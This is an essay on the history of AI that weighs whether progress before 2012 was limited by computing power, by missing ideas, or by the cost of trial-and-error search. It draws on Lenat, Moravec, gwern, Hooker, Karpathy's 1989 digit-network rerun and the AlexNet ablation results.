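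Lenat and Feigenbaum argued more generally that search time often grows exponentially with the size of the task. Faster or more parallel hardware divides that time by a constant, whereas knowledge may reduce the exponent. Suppose a program has ten options at each step and must look 12 steps ahead, which gives 10¹² sequences. A computer a million times faster cuts the time by a factor of a million, however many steps there are. Knowledge that rules out seven of the ten options at each step leaves 3¹² sequences, about 530,000, which is a reduction by a factor of nearly two million. At 24 steps, the same knowledge reduces the number of sequences by a factor of more than three trillion.

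This depends on the task getting harder indefinitely, and they recognised that some tasks don't. To beat every human at chess or understand speech in real time, a program needs to reach a fixed level, and a large enough speed-up "really could solve the problem". They also listed perception and movement among the areas where their principle might not apply. So they agreed with Moravec about much of what he had measured, but disagreed about how much of intelligence it represented. Moravec told Hanson that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought".

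### Could a program learn what it needed to know?

Lenat's program Eurisko used rules of thumb to discover new concepts, and it ran for several thousand hours of processor time on half a dozen subjects. Lenat had expected processor time to eventually limit it, but he and Feigenbaum concluded that it stalled because it started with too little everyday knowledge to build on. Nobody had tested this judgement by giving Eurisko either far more knowledge or far more compute. Eurisko also used little compute by later standards. If its machines ran at the usual 1 MIPS, a 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 could have repeated the work in a few days.

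Eurisko's failure mattered because learning could undermine the contrast between compute and knowledge. Under the Knowledge Principle, a competent program must know a lot, but the principle doesn't cover how it acquires that knowledge. Compute is no replacement for knowledge that people have to enter by hand, but if a program can learn from examples, compute and data can supply the knowledge, and a shortage of knowledge may really be a shortage of compute. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program learns quickly only when it already knows a great deal, so engineers would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand.

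Minsky and Papert had been even more doubtful about learning in neural networks with several layers. In 1971 they suspected, but said they couldn't prove, that no algorithm could find good solutions for such networks by small local improvements. Backpropagation later trained them this way. Their mistake gives some support to McCarthy's version of the view, since two leaders of the field lacked an important idea and doubted it was possible. It fits the knowledge version less well, because the missing idea was a general method for learning.

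### Predictions for the three tests

If ideas or knowledge were missing, an old program should make the same mistakes on a modern computer, only faster. This is almost certainly true of an expert system such as PUFF, which would have the same 55 rules at any speed. For a program that learns, the prediction could easily fail. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among vain hopes, so they would have been wrong if a network from 1989 became far better just by being made larger and trained on more examples.

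If AI lacked ideas and knowledge rather than computing power, modern techniques should do well on old machines. McCarthy's version of the view requires this most clearly, since he thought the machines of his day might be enough for human-level intelligence. If the best later techniques turn out to be useless without later hardware, his claim becomes much less believable, although a defender could still say that the right technique is undiscovered.

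If AI lacked ideas or knowledge rather than computing power, projects with unusually powerful computers should have gained little from them, except in tasks such as chess where speed can be enough. The AI machines of the 1980s fit this prediction well, but they would also fit if AI had lacked both compute and know-how. A better test of the knowledge version is to add knowledge without changing the hardware. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that fewer than a million entries, each describing one concept, would significantly improve performance, and that typing them in would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Lenat had already started a project, Cyc, to do this.

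## The view that slow computers kept the right methods from being found

Moravec thought that AI lacked computing power, and McCarthy thought that it lacked ideas. A third view is that AI lacked ideas because it lacked computing power. On this view, the main obstacle was that researchers could not test enough ideas to find the ones that worked. If so, a faster computer in 1985 might have done little for existing programs, but it would have helped researchers find better ones sooner.

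In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 digit network, gives an example of slow machines delaying an idea. He recalls that neural networks used simple on/off units from the 1950s to the 1980s, largely because multiplication was so slow. With on/off inputs, a computer can total the weights by addition alone. But backpropagation relies on small changes to the weights, which usually leave an on/off unit's output unchanged. Backpropagation needs units that respond smoothly, and LeCun says these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations per second. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to as early as 1963, long before most researchers had a machine that could test it.

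### Gwern's trap

The fullest statement of this view is the essay by gwern that describes the Catch-22 of failed runs. It argues that neural networks were in a trap:

1. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive neural networks on existing supercomputers, and the results would have justified spending more.
2. People aren't clever enough to work out those techniques by thought alone, or to prove their value without running them. They had to build many prototypes that failed.
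3. While computers are slow and datasets small, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. General methods, which must learn nearly everything, do worst.
4. Nobody can yet run the general methods at a large size, so nobody can show that they will eventually win. Talk of the computers of 2010 or 2030 sounds like wishful thinking.
5. Funders and researchers therefore choose rival methods. Neural networks get little research and keep doing badly, and people go on ignoring them even as the cost of trying them falls.
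6. Computers get cheaper anyway. Eventually a researcher with one GPU and almost no funding can afford enough failures to find the techniques and set new records.

Gwern argues that if researchers had known the techniques from the start, AI would have improved gradually from the 1980s instead of surprising everyone. Gwern also considers good ideas plentiful. For example, researchers in the 1980s introduced residual connections, which carry a signal past some of a network's layers. These connections had no effect then, and other researchers reinvented them in 2015.

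### What 200 trials cost

LeCun's 1989 network took three days to train on a workstation, and a 2022 laptop can do the same training in about 90 seconds. Suppose one design in 200 works, and researchers can only find it by trying designs at random.

| | Three-day runs | 90-second runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 200 trials | 600 days | 5 hours |
| Trials in a year on one machine | About 120 | About 350,000 |
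| Time for a 95% chance of success (598 trials) | Nearly 5 years | 15 hours |

A team would have about a 37% chance of failing 200 times in a row. Slow runs also make it hard to recognise a bad idea. Suppose a funder thinks a method is equally likely to work at this rate or not at all. After a year of failed three-day runs, the funder should still give it about a 35% chance of working. On the laptop, the same number of failures takes three hours, and by the end of the day there could be enough to bring the estimate below 5%.

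The table leaves out the researcher's time. If each trial takes half a day to plan and analyse, 200 trials take 100 working days however fast the computer is. The laptop's advantage then shrinks from nearly 3,000-fold to about fourfold, unless a program can choose the designs.

Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) ran a search of that kind in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*. Their program created 7,500 vision models by randomly choosing settings such as the number of filters in each layer and the rules for learning them. Each model learned from video, and the team then tested how well it helped a simple classifier tell cars from planes. Scores ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to more than 80%. The best models generally beat five leading vision systems on further tests, including one with photographs of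 faces.

The search took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles. Pinto and colleagues estimated that it would have taken more than two years with conventional software at the same cost. They found that only about one model in 500 was good, so a team that built a few by hand would probably have missed the good ones. When such a model fails, they wrote, researchers can't tell whether the ideas behind it are wrong or whether it was put together badly or on too small a scale.

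This is the best direct evidence for a search constraint, but the numbers are uncertain. The rate of one in 500 matches the team's decision to keep the top five models from each batch of 2,500. The team also acknowledged that better code for ordinary processors would have narrowed the speed gap. Even without the consoles, 500 trials would have taken only about seven weeks, so a team in 2009 could still have found a good model. The same search would have been impractical in 1990. By Moravec's figures, AI programs then ran at 1/500 of the speed they had reached by 1998, and at that ratio seven weeks of computing would have taken more than sixty years.

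### The hardware lottery

Computers also differ in what they do well. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the CPU, the ordinary processor, which works through complicated instructions one after another and exchanges data with memory through a single channel. This suits many programs, but neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and GPUs can do thousands of those multiplications at once. In her account, it was a fluke that chips made for video games suited neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that learned to classify cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

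Hooker goes too far in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs, because LeCun had done it in 1989. But poorly suited hardware and software did make every trial slower. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, the languages of symbolic AI. LeCun and Léon Bottou started writing their own neural network simulator in 1987, but it became open source only in 2002, when, LeCun recalls, few people were still interested. Outsiders who wanted to try the method in the 1990s had to write most of the software first, and would have had to even with faster chips.

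Another of Hooker's examples is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a programmable computer. Babbage never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later, when they had electronic parts developed for radio and radar. The lack of hardware mostly kept Babbage from running a design he already had, but the example also shows that a good idea can disappear if nobody can demonstrate it.

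A hardware lottery is much harder to identify while it is happening. Neural networks are a convincing case only because they succeeded later. Capsule networks, a newer design for computer vision, run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs. They might have beaten convolutional networks on different chips, or they might just be worse. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

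*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence what hardware gets built. LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories tried this in the early 1990s with its ANNA chip, which ran a convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstations. The chip came close to commercial use, but software on standard processors replaced it. LeCun concludes that specialised hardware does not enable new methods, and that earlier neural network chips failed partly because they were inflexible. Researchers still looking for a good design need to keep changing it, so a chip that is fast for only one kind of network doesn't help them much.

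Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, took a broader view in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, writing that progress had for decades been "upper bounded by the computing infrastructure and the software ecosystem". He gave much of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to the people behind Google Image Search and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Those two services helped researchers collect and check the labelled pictures it was trained on. A reply to his post compared this to James Watt's steam engine, which leaked until John Wilkinson bored its cylinders with the technique he used for cannon.

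An upper bound is a weaker claim than a binding constraint, because raising the bound would have changed nothing if something else was keeping AI far below it. Karpathy's list includes data and software as well as compute, so it supports the idea that many things had to be in place more than it supports gwern's emphasis on failed runs.

### Is this just the claim that computers were too slow?

A commenter in the forum thread *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that progress in algorithms "is just 'compute' in a trenchcoat", because it comes from using compute for trial and error. If so, saying that ideas were missing would be almost the same as saying that computers were too slow. Another commenter replies that researchers do this trial and error in many small runs, so it depends much less on the largest machines.

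If the main difficulty in 1985 was running the right program, researchers needed the biggest machine available, but if it was finding that program, they needed many small runs and the patience to keep going. The search view is also consistent with part of McCarthy's position, since it implies that existing computers could have done far more with the right program. The disagreement is over whether researchers could have found that program by thinking, which the search view holds was unlikely.

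Robin Hanson separated the same two possibilities in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He noticed that algorithms in many areas of computing had improved about as fast as hardware. On one production-planning problem, fifteen years of faster processors gave a speed-up of roughly 1,000 times, and better algorithms gave a further factor of 43,000. Hanson suggested that ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful and that faster hardware lets people explore more of them. But he added that people might already have known the better algorithms and been unable to use them on small machines, and similar growth rates are consistent with both explanations.

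### Could a funder have broken the trap?

According to gwern, there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks triumph in the 1970s and progress comes decades early. Inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because there was little anyone could have trained with it. This argument is convincing for the 1970s but much less so for the 1990s, partly because gwern also claims that supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations years before they did. Someone willing to fund enough failed attempts might have found the right methods earlier.

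Some funders were interested in neural networks. In 1988 The Scientist reported, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, that a study for DARPA had suggested spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years. That November DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months for neural networks and hardware to run them, according to *The Nation* (1988), a news column in the Los Angeles Times. It would decide whether to spend more after seeing the results. The funding came to about $23 million a year, which was less than half the rate the study had suggested but still substantial.

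Whether such money could have bought success depends on the size of the network. Twenty workstations could complete 200 three-day runs in a month. At $10,000 each, Moravec's price for a mid-1980s Sun, they would cost $200,000, and DARPA could easily have paid several times that. But a network that needed a thousand times as much calculation would take more than eight years to train once on one workstation. More workstations would not help unless someone could divide a single run among them.

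A funder in 1990 could therefore have paid for a thorough search among small networks. Its value would have depended on whether techniques that work in small networks also work in large ones. Some techniques work in both. Epoch AI reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, helped the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common today. But a researcher on the study discussed in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* says that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods in small ones. Researchers limited to small networks would have rejected those techniques.

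DARPA had also tried to speed up AI, spending about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing program between 1983 and 1993. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of the program, gwern concludes that the time was not ripe, because the expert systems did not scale even though the faster hardware arrived. This shows that ample funding can't make every method work. Since the program relied on expert systems for its AI, its results are weak evidence of what the same money would have done for neural networks.

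A funder with unusual beliefs did make a difference later. From about 2003, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research paid for projects, workshops and summer schools through which LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio tried to revive neural networks. LeCun says enough researchers were interested again by 2007, several years before AlexNet. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a later essay about GPT-3, gwern himself writes that once hardware is plentiful, the limit is "less hardware than human". The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, saying that neural networks had needed "conviction" as well as data and compute. So gwern is probably right that nobody could have had modern AI in the 1970s, but a determined funder in the 1990s could plausibly have sped up progress by some years.

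### Evidence that would count against the search view

The view would be hard to defend if the missing techniques turned out to be few and simple enough to find in a few dozen small runs, because slow computers would then do little to explain the delay. It would also be weaker if some group had run thousands of trials early on and still found nothing, which would suggest that the method needed more data or an idea nobody was trying.

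By the late 1990s a neural network system built by LeCun's team was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank cheques in the United States, yet machine learning researchers were turning to support vector machines in the same decade. Since this commercial success didn't win them back, poor early results can't fully explain why they left neural networks. A defender of this view could answer that handwriting was one of the few tasks with enough labelled examples, so success there was weak evidence that neural networks would work on other tasks.

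People can use the search view, like its two rivals, to excuse almost any failure, but Hanson's version is easier to test. Chips had stopped getting much faster at running steps in sequence but were still getting better at running many at once. If hardware sets the pace of discovery, sequential algorithms should have started to improve more slowly, while parallel ones kept improving at their old rate. Hanson would be wrong if both kinds kept improving equally fast.

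## Old neural networks on new computers, and new techniques on old ones

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a small convolutional network, with 9,760 weights, that could read the digits of American postal codes. It was trained on 7,291 grey images of single digits, each 16 × 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the images, which ran for three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The network then misread 5.0% of 2,007 digits that were not in the training set.

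Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network in 2022 and changed a few things at a time. He believed the original images were lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking images from MNIST, a later public collection of handwritten digits, to the old size. The original images seem to have survived, however. Stanford University hosts a set from LeCun's laboratory with exactly the same numbers of training and test digits as the 1989 data, and Florida State University describes the images as digits scanned from envelopes, then straightened and scaled to 16 × 16 pixels. Stanford's page calls the test digits notoriously "difficult" and rates a 2.5% error as excellent. Karpathy's substitutes may well be easier, so it is safer to compare his versions of the network with each other than with the 1989 result.

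### What each change was worth

Karpathy's laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the Sun. The network misread 4.09% of the test digits. Karpathy also used the extra speed to train the original network for longer. More passes through the same images did not substantially improve it, so additional compute hardly helped with this design and these data.

He then added techniques that researchers had adopted since 1989, keeping the network the same size.

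| Version (each row keeps the changes above it) | Passes through the images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifted images | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU units | 80 | 1.59% |

The 1989 version measured the network's error as the squared distance between each output and its target. Cross-entropy instead treats the outputs as probabilities and heavily penalises a confident wrong answer. With cross-entropy, the network got every training digit right but did no better than before on new ones, so it was partly memorising.

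AdamW is a rule for adjusting the weights. It uses a separate step size for each weight, based on that weight's recent error signals, and also pulls all weights gently towards zero, which discourages memorising. Shifting each image by up to one pixel gives the network slightly different examples without any extra labelling. Dropout randomly switches off some units during training, in this case a quarter of those feeding the largest layer, so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Karpathy found that ReLU units alone made little difference, so most of the last gain came from dropout.

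Together the changes cut the mistakes from 82 to 32. They would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to between ten and twelve, which was feasible for a laboratory willing to wait. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Karpathy judged each change on the same 2,007 digits, but a drop of fifty mistakes is too large to be due to chance.

More data also helped, though less.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
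|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Later techniques | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The drop from 1.59% to 1.25% means seven or eight fewer misclassified digits, which could be luck. The drop from 4.09% to 2.74% is less likely to be luck, but it came from more computation as well as more data. Karpathy trained that version for 100 passes, so it processed 5 million images instead of 168,000, which took about thirty times as much calculation. On the Sun workstation, it would have taken three months. A laboratory in 1989 with 50,000 labelled digits would have needed a faster computer to make full use of them.

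Karpathy concluded that someone sent back to 1989 would eventually need a bigger computer to make further progress. He had run out of easy improvements. A tiny transformer did worse than the convolutional network at the same size. Many other inventions since 1989, such as residual connections, mainly help much larger networks. His conclusion is reasonable, but he didn't train a larger network on the digits to check it.

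His results fit the view that ideas were missing better than the other two views, at least for this program in 1989. Some of the missing ideas didn't need large machines. Shifted images and dropout helped a network of fewer than 10,000 weights, so anyone who had tried them on the Sun would have seen the benefit within two weeks. Proponents of the search view can reply that Karpathy knew which techniques to try. At ten days a run, a researcher with one workstation could test only about 36 ideas a year, including the bad ones.

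### A plain network with 12 million weights

Karpathy did not include a larger network, but researchers had in a sense already tried one with a cruder design. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used ordinary backpropagation to train the plainest kind of network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. By then most researchers working on MNIST had moved on to more complicated methods. Cireşan and colleagues wondered whether big plain networks really failed or "just need more training time".

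They trained five networks, with between 1.3 and 12.1 million weights, on a graphics card. The best one misread 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, or 0.35%, compared with the previous record of 0.39%. A difference of four digits is too small to prove that the plain network was better than the complicated methods, but the network had caught up with them. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks.

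The best single network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card. An ordinary processor was about 40 times slower and would have needed about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so the same run would then have taken more than ten years. The run made over 10¹⁵ weight updates. Assuming about six operations per update, it needed roughly 100,000 times as much arithmetic as the 1989 digit reader, and the Sun workstation would have taken some 800 years to finish it. This is a running constraint of the kind Moravec had in mind, since the training procedure was old but nobody could have run it at this size.

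Part of the recipe was newer. A network with 12 million weights would soon memorise 60,000 pictures, so the program distorted every picture afresh before each pass. It rotated, stretched and skewed them and added small wobbles like those of an unsteady hand, which meant the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. The wobbles came from Simard and colleagues, who used them in 2003 to train a convolutional network that reached 0.40% error. On this task, a better design could replace an enormous amount of computing power, since their network had achieved nearly the same result seven years earlier with far fewer weights and no graphics card.

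Size also contributed less than the record suggests. The smallest of the five networks had a ninth as many weights as the largest and trained in a fifth of the time, but it made fourteen more mistakes, for an error rate of 0.49%. The network with the most layers, nine hidden layers of 1,000 units each, had an error rate of 0.44%, worse than two of the networks with fewer layers.

### Why deep networks were hard to train

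Many researchers had expected the nine-layer network not to learn at all, because of the vanishing-gradient problem. Backpropagation sends an error signal backward through the network, multiplying it at each layer by the connection weights and by the slope of the activation function, the curve that turns a unit's total input into its output. If these factors usually multiply to less than one, the signal shrinks exponentially. The S-shaped logistic curve, for example, has a slope of at most ¼. If the weights don't compensate, the signal is at most 1/260,000 of its original strength after nine layers, and the first layers hardly learn.

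The starting weights therefore matter a great deal. Before training, the factor per layer is roughly

g = f′ × s × √n,

where f′ is the slope of the activation function, s is the typical size of a starting weight (its standard deviation) and n is the number of units in the layer. Cireşan and colleagues drew the starting weights evenly from between −0.05 and 0.05, which makes s about 0.029. Their activation function has a slope of about 1.14 near zero. With 1,000 units in a layer, g comes to 1.04, and the signal passes through nine layers at close to full strength. With only 100 units, the same starting weights would give 0.33, and after nine layers the signal would be down to about 1/20,000. This calculation ignores the flatter parts of the curve, but it shows how someone could pick a reasonable-looking range of weights, watch a deep network fail and blame the depth.

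Hinton later regretted this mistake of using starting weights that were too small. Choosing s to suit n fixes it and takes no extra compute. LeCun's group already scaled its starting weights to the number of inputs in 1989, though Karpathy suspects that the printed formula is missing a square root. Changing the activation function can also help. A ReLU unit has a slope of exactly one whenever its input is positive, so it does not weaken the signal.

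Neither remedy matters much in a shallow network, which is why ReLU units alone helped Karpathy's four-layer network so little. This supports the search view more than the rest of his experiment does. Researchers whose computers could train only small, shallow networks had little reason to look for the remedies and would have seen little improvement if they had found them. From 2006, some groups avoided the problem by training the layers one at a time before training them together. Cireşan and colleagues managed without this extra stage.

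The LSTM, a network for sequences that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, also did well on later machines. It keeps information in memory cells that let the error signal travel back over many steps without fading. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), Schmidhuber credits "faster computers of 2009" when describing how LSTM networks won three contests in reading connected handwriting that year. But hardware was not the only change, because his student Alex Graves had trained the networks with a newer procedure for matching a long input to a shorter string of labels.

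### A transformer on a PDP-11

The reverse test runs a recent technique on an old machine. In 2026 the programmer dbrll's *ATTN/11* trained a transformer with one layer and 1,216 weights on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The network learned to reverse a string of eight digits. This is a toy task, but the digits' values alone don't determine the answer, so the network has to use the transformer's attention mechanism to learn which position to copy each digit from.

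Training took five and a half minutes and used 19 kilobytes of memory. The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours, and perhaps a week on an IBM 1130 from 1965. dbrll made training about seventy times faster by choosing a separate learning rate for each type of layer, replacing decimal arithmetic with scaled whole numbers and writing the program in assembly language.

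So the machine had some hardware overhang, because it could train a type of network that nobody described until 2017. But dbrll started with a design that was known to work and tested the arithmetic on a modern computer first. Someone in 1975 would also have had to invent attention, and a toy model that reverses digits would have given them little reason to think attention was important.

### Could a 1960s computer have trained the digit reader?

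The 1989 network is a more useful target, since it did a real job. Reading one digit takes about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition. Training takes about three times as much work as reading, because the program also has to pass the error back and work out the change to each weight. Over the whole run the network saw 167,693 images, so the total is

64,000 × 2 × 3 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

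At a million operations per second, that takes about 18 hours.

The Control Data 6600, a supercomputer that went on sale in 1964, could reach that speed and at best about three times that. The PDP-10, from 1966, ran just under a million instructions per second by Moravec's figures, but one useful operation usually takes several instructions. The Sun, rated at about 10 MIPS, took three days to finish the run, which works out to one useful operation for every 40 instructions. A 1-MIPS machine with equally inefficient software would have needed a month.

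Careful programming could have shortened this. By the same counting method, dbrll's program performs at least 57,000 operations per training step, and each step took just under a second. At that speed, even the PDP-11 would have finished training the digit reader in about twelve days, assuming its coarse arithmetic was precise enough and it had enough memory.

A larger machine would have had enough memory. The program needs about 20,000 numbers for the weights, their error signals and the outputs of the units, and a PDP-10 could address 262,000 locations. The training images contain 1.9 million pixels, too many to hold at once, but the program processes one image at a time and could have read them from tape. Frank Rosenblatt built a network of this size in hardware. His speech recogniser Tobermory, which he worked on from 1961 to 1967, stored 12,000 weights in magnetic cores, according to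 *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024).

A computer engineer commenting on *the perceptron controversy*, a post about the decline of early neural networks, objects that such networks were a poor fit for early computers. Those machines saved money by keeping most data on tape or disk and running a small program over it, but a neural network needs every weight for every answer. This is a serious problem for a large network, but not for one with 20,000 weights.

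Another commenter argues that 1960s machines could also have trained TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s that needed about 2 × 10¹³ operations. He assumes that a million operations per second cost one dollar in 1970, but Moravec put the price of a PDP-10 at about a million dollars. Even with perfect software, TD-Gammon would have taken more than seven months on such a machine, so the practical limit lay somewhere between the two programs.

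A single training run looks affordable. If a laboratory spread the price of a million-dollar computer over five years, the machine cost about $550 a day, so training the digit reader would have used between $400 and $16,000 in machine time. But two hundred trials to find the design would have occupied the computer for between five months and sixteen years, and other people needed it too.

Collecting the data would have been tedious but feasible. The Post Office introduced ZIP codes only in 1963, and someone would have had to scan 9,298 digits with the rare and clumsy equipment of the time. Labelling them at ten seconds each would have taken 26 hours. The finished program might not have been accurate enough for the Post Office, however. If it got 5% of digits wrong and its mistakes were independent, it would read a whole five-digit code correctly only 77% of the time. With Karpathy's later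 techniques, the figure would be about 92%.

### The missing algorithm

The 1960s laboratories clearly lacked a way to train more than one layer. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could adjust the first layer of a network if the second was fixed, and Rosenblatt could adjust the last layer if the earlier ones were fixed. According to Liu, Widrow later said that they would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Nils Nilsson remembered the head of his group at the Stanford Research Institute filling sheets of squared paper with schemes for changing the weights, none of which seemed to work.

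These groups had built machines and badly wanted the algorithm, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain why they didn't find it. Widrow attributed this to his units, which switched sharply between two values, while backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly. According to LeCun, researchers used on/off units partly because multiplication was slow, so hardware may have made the algorithm harder to discover. But Rosenblatt discussed units with continuous outputs in his book and still didn't consider gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

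The mathematics of backpropagation existed long before deep learning. *Historical Context and Timeline* traces its core to Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis of 1970 and its first clear use for networks with several layers to Paul Werbos's doctoral thesis of 1974. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) also dates the method to 1970, with a precursor in 1960, but puts its application to neural networks in 1982. The dates differ partly because historians disagree about what counts as backpropagation.

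The objections Werbos met had little to do with slow computers. His thesis committee first wanted theorems and later called the work too simple for a Harvard doctorate. Minsky told him that biologists believed a neuron either fires or doesn't, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise. In a later interview Minsky blamed a shortage of good ideas for the decline of neural networks, though he added that the computers of 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" for backpropagation.

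Hinton also resisted the method for several years in the early 1980s, because he expected it to get stuck at poor solutions and preferred another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine. When Boltzmann machines disappointed him, he tried backpropagation on a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. At first he thought it had failed, because the weights did not look as he expected, but then he saw that the error was zero. That network has 48 connections, and a computer from 1965 could have trained it.

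## Could the 2012 image-recognition breakthrough have come earlier?

In the autumn of 2012, a convolutional network now known as AlexNet won a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. It was much like the 1989 digit reader but had about six thousand times as many weights. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. If the same network could have run in 2007 or 1997, slow computers do not explain the whole delay.

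The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each team trained its program on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and the organisers then tested it on new ones. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct category was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2% (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

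### Eight layers on two graphics cards

AlexNet takes in a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 11 × 11 pixels, across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Four more convolutional layers each detect patterns in the previous layer's output. Three ordinary layers follow, in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer, and the last gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights.

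Little of this was new. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes AlexNet's "striking resemblance" to LeNet, LeCun's family of digit-reading networks from the 1990s. The main difference was size. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that a document-reading network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many weights as AlexNet.

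Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two GTX 580s, graphics cards that Nvidia sold for video games. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so he put half of the filters on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days, for about 90 passes through the pictures.

AlexNet's winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which accounts for eight of the eleven percentage points by which AlexNet beat the runner-up. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers.

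### What each part was worth

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of the design by removing them. The dropout figure below comes from an earlier network that fitted on one card. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) describes that network. Top-1 error counts only the program's first guess.

| Change | Points off top-1 error | Points off top-5 error |
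|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 6.2 | not given |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Keeping any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
| A second card, with about twice as many filters | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| First training on all 15 million pictures, with one extra layer | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Averaging the guesses for ten crops of each picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Damping a unit when its neighbours respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
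| Randomly varying the colours of the training pictures | over 1 | not given |

Depth mattered more than the number of weights in the 2012 network. Each convolutional layer held at most 1% of the weights, yet removing a middle one lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

The rectified (ReLU) units reached a given training error six times faster than tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, in a test on a much smaller network and a set of tiny pictures called CIFAR-10. A sixfold increase in compute would have saved about as much time. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, each run with tanh units would have taken about a month. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks with the older units.

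Dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in two of the last layers during training, kept the network from memorising its training pictures but roughly doubled the training time. It cut the earlier network's top-1 error from 48.6% to 42.4%. The best result by any other method was 45.7%, so the earlier network would not have set a record without dropout.

These figures come close to the test for a binding constraint, which is to change one input and hold the rest fixed. For this team in 2012, a second card added 1.7 points and one new technique added 6.2. The comparison is rough, because the gains come from two different networks and need not add up. It also starts from hardware that could already train such a network in days, so it can't be used to judge how much more compute would have helped in 1997.

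### When the parts became available

| Ingredient | Date |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| Programmable graphics chips | about 2001 |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 2005 |
| Convolutional networks on graphics chips | 2006 |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for general programming of its chips | announced 2006, released 2007 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| Rectified units, in the form that AlexNet's makers adopted | 2010 |
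| GTX 580 cards in use for convolutional networks | January 2011 |
| Dropout | July 2012 |

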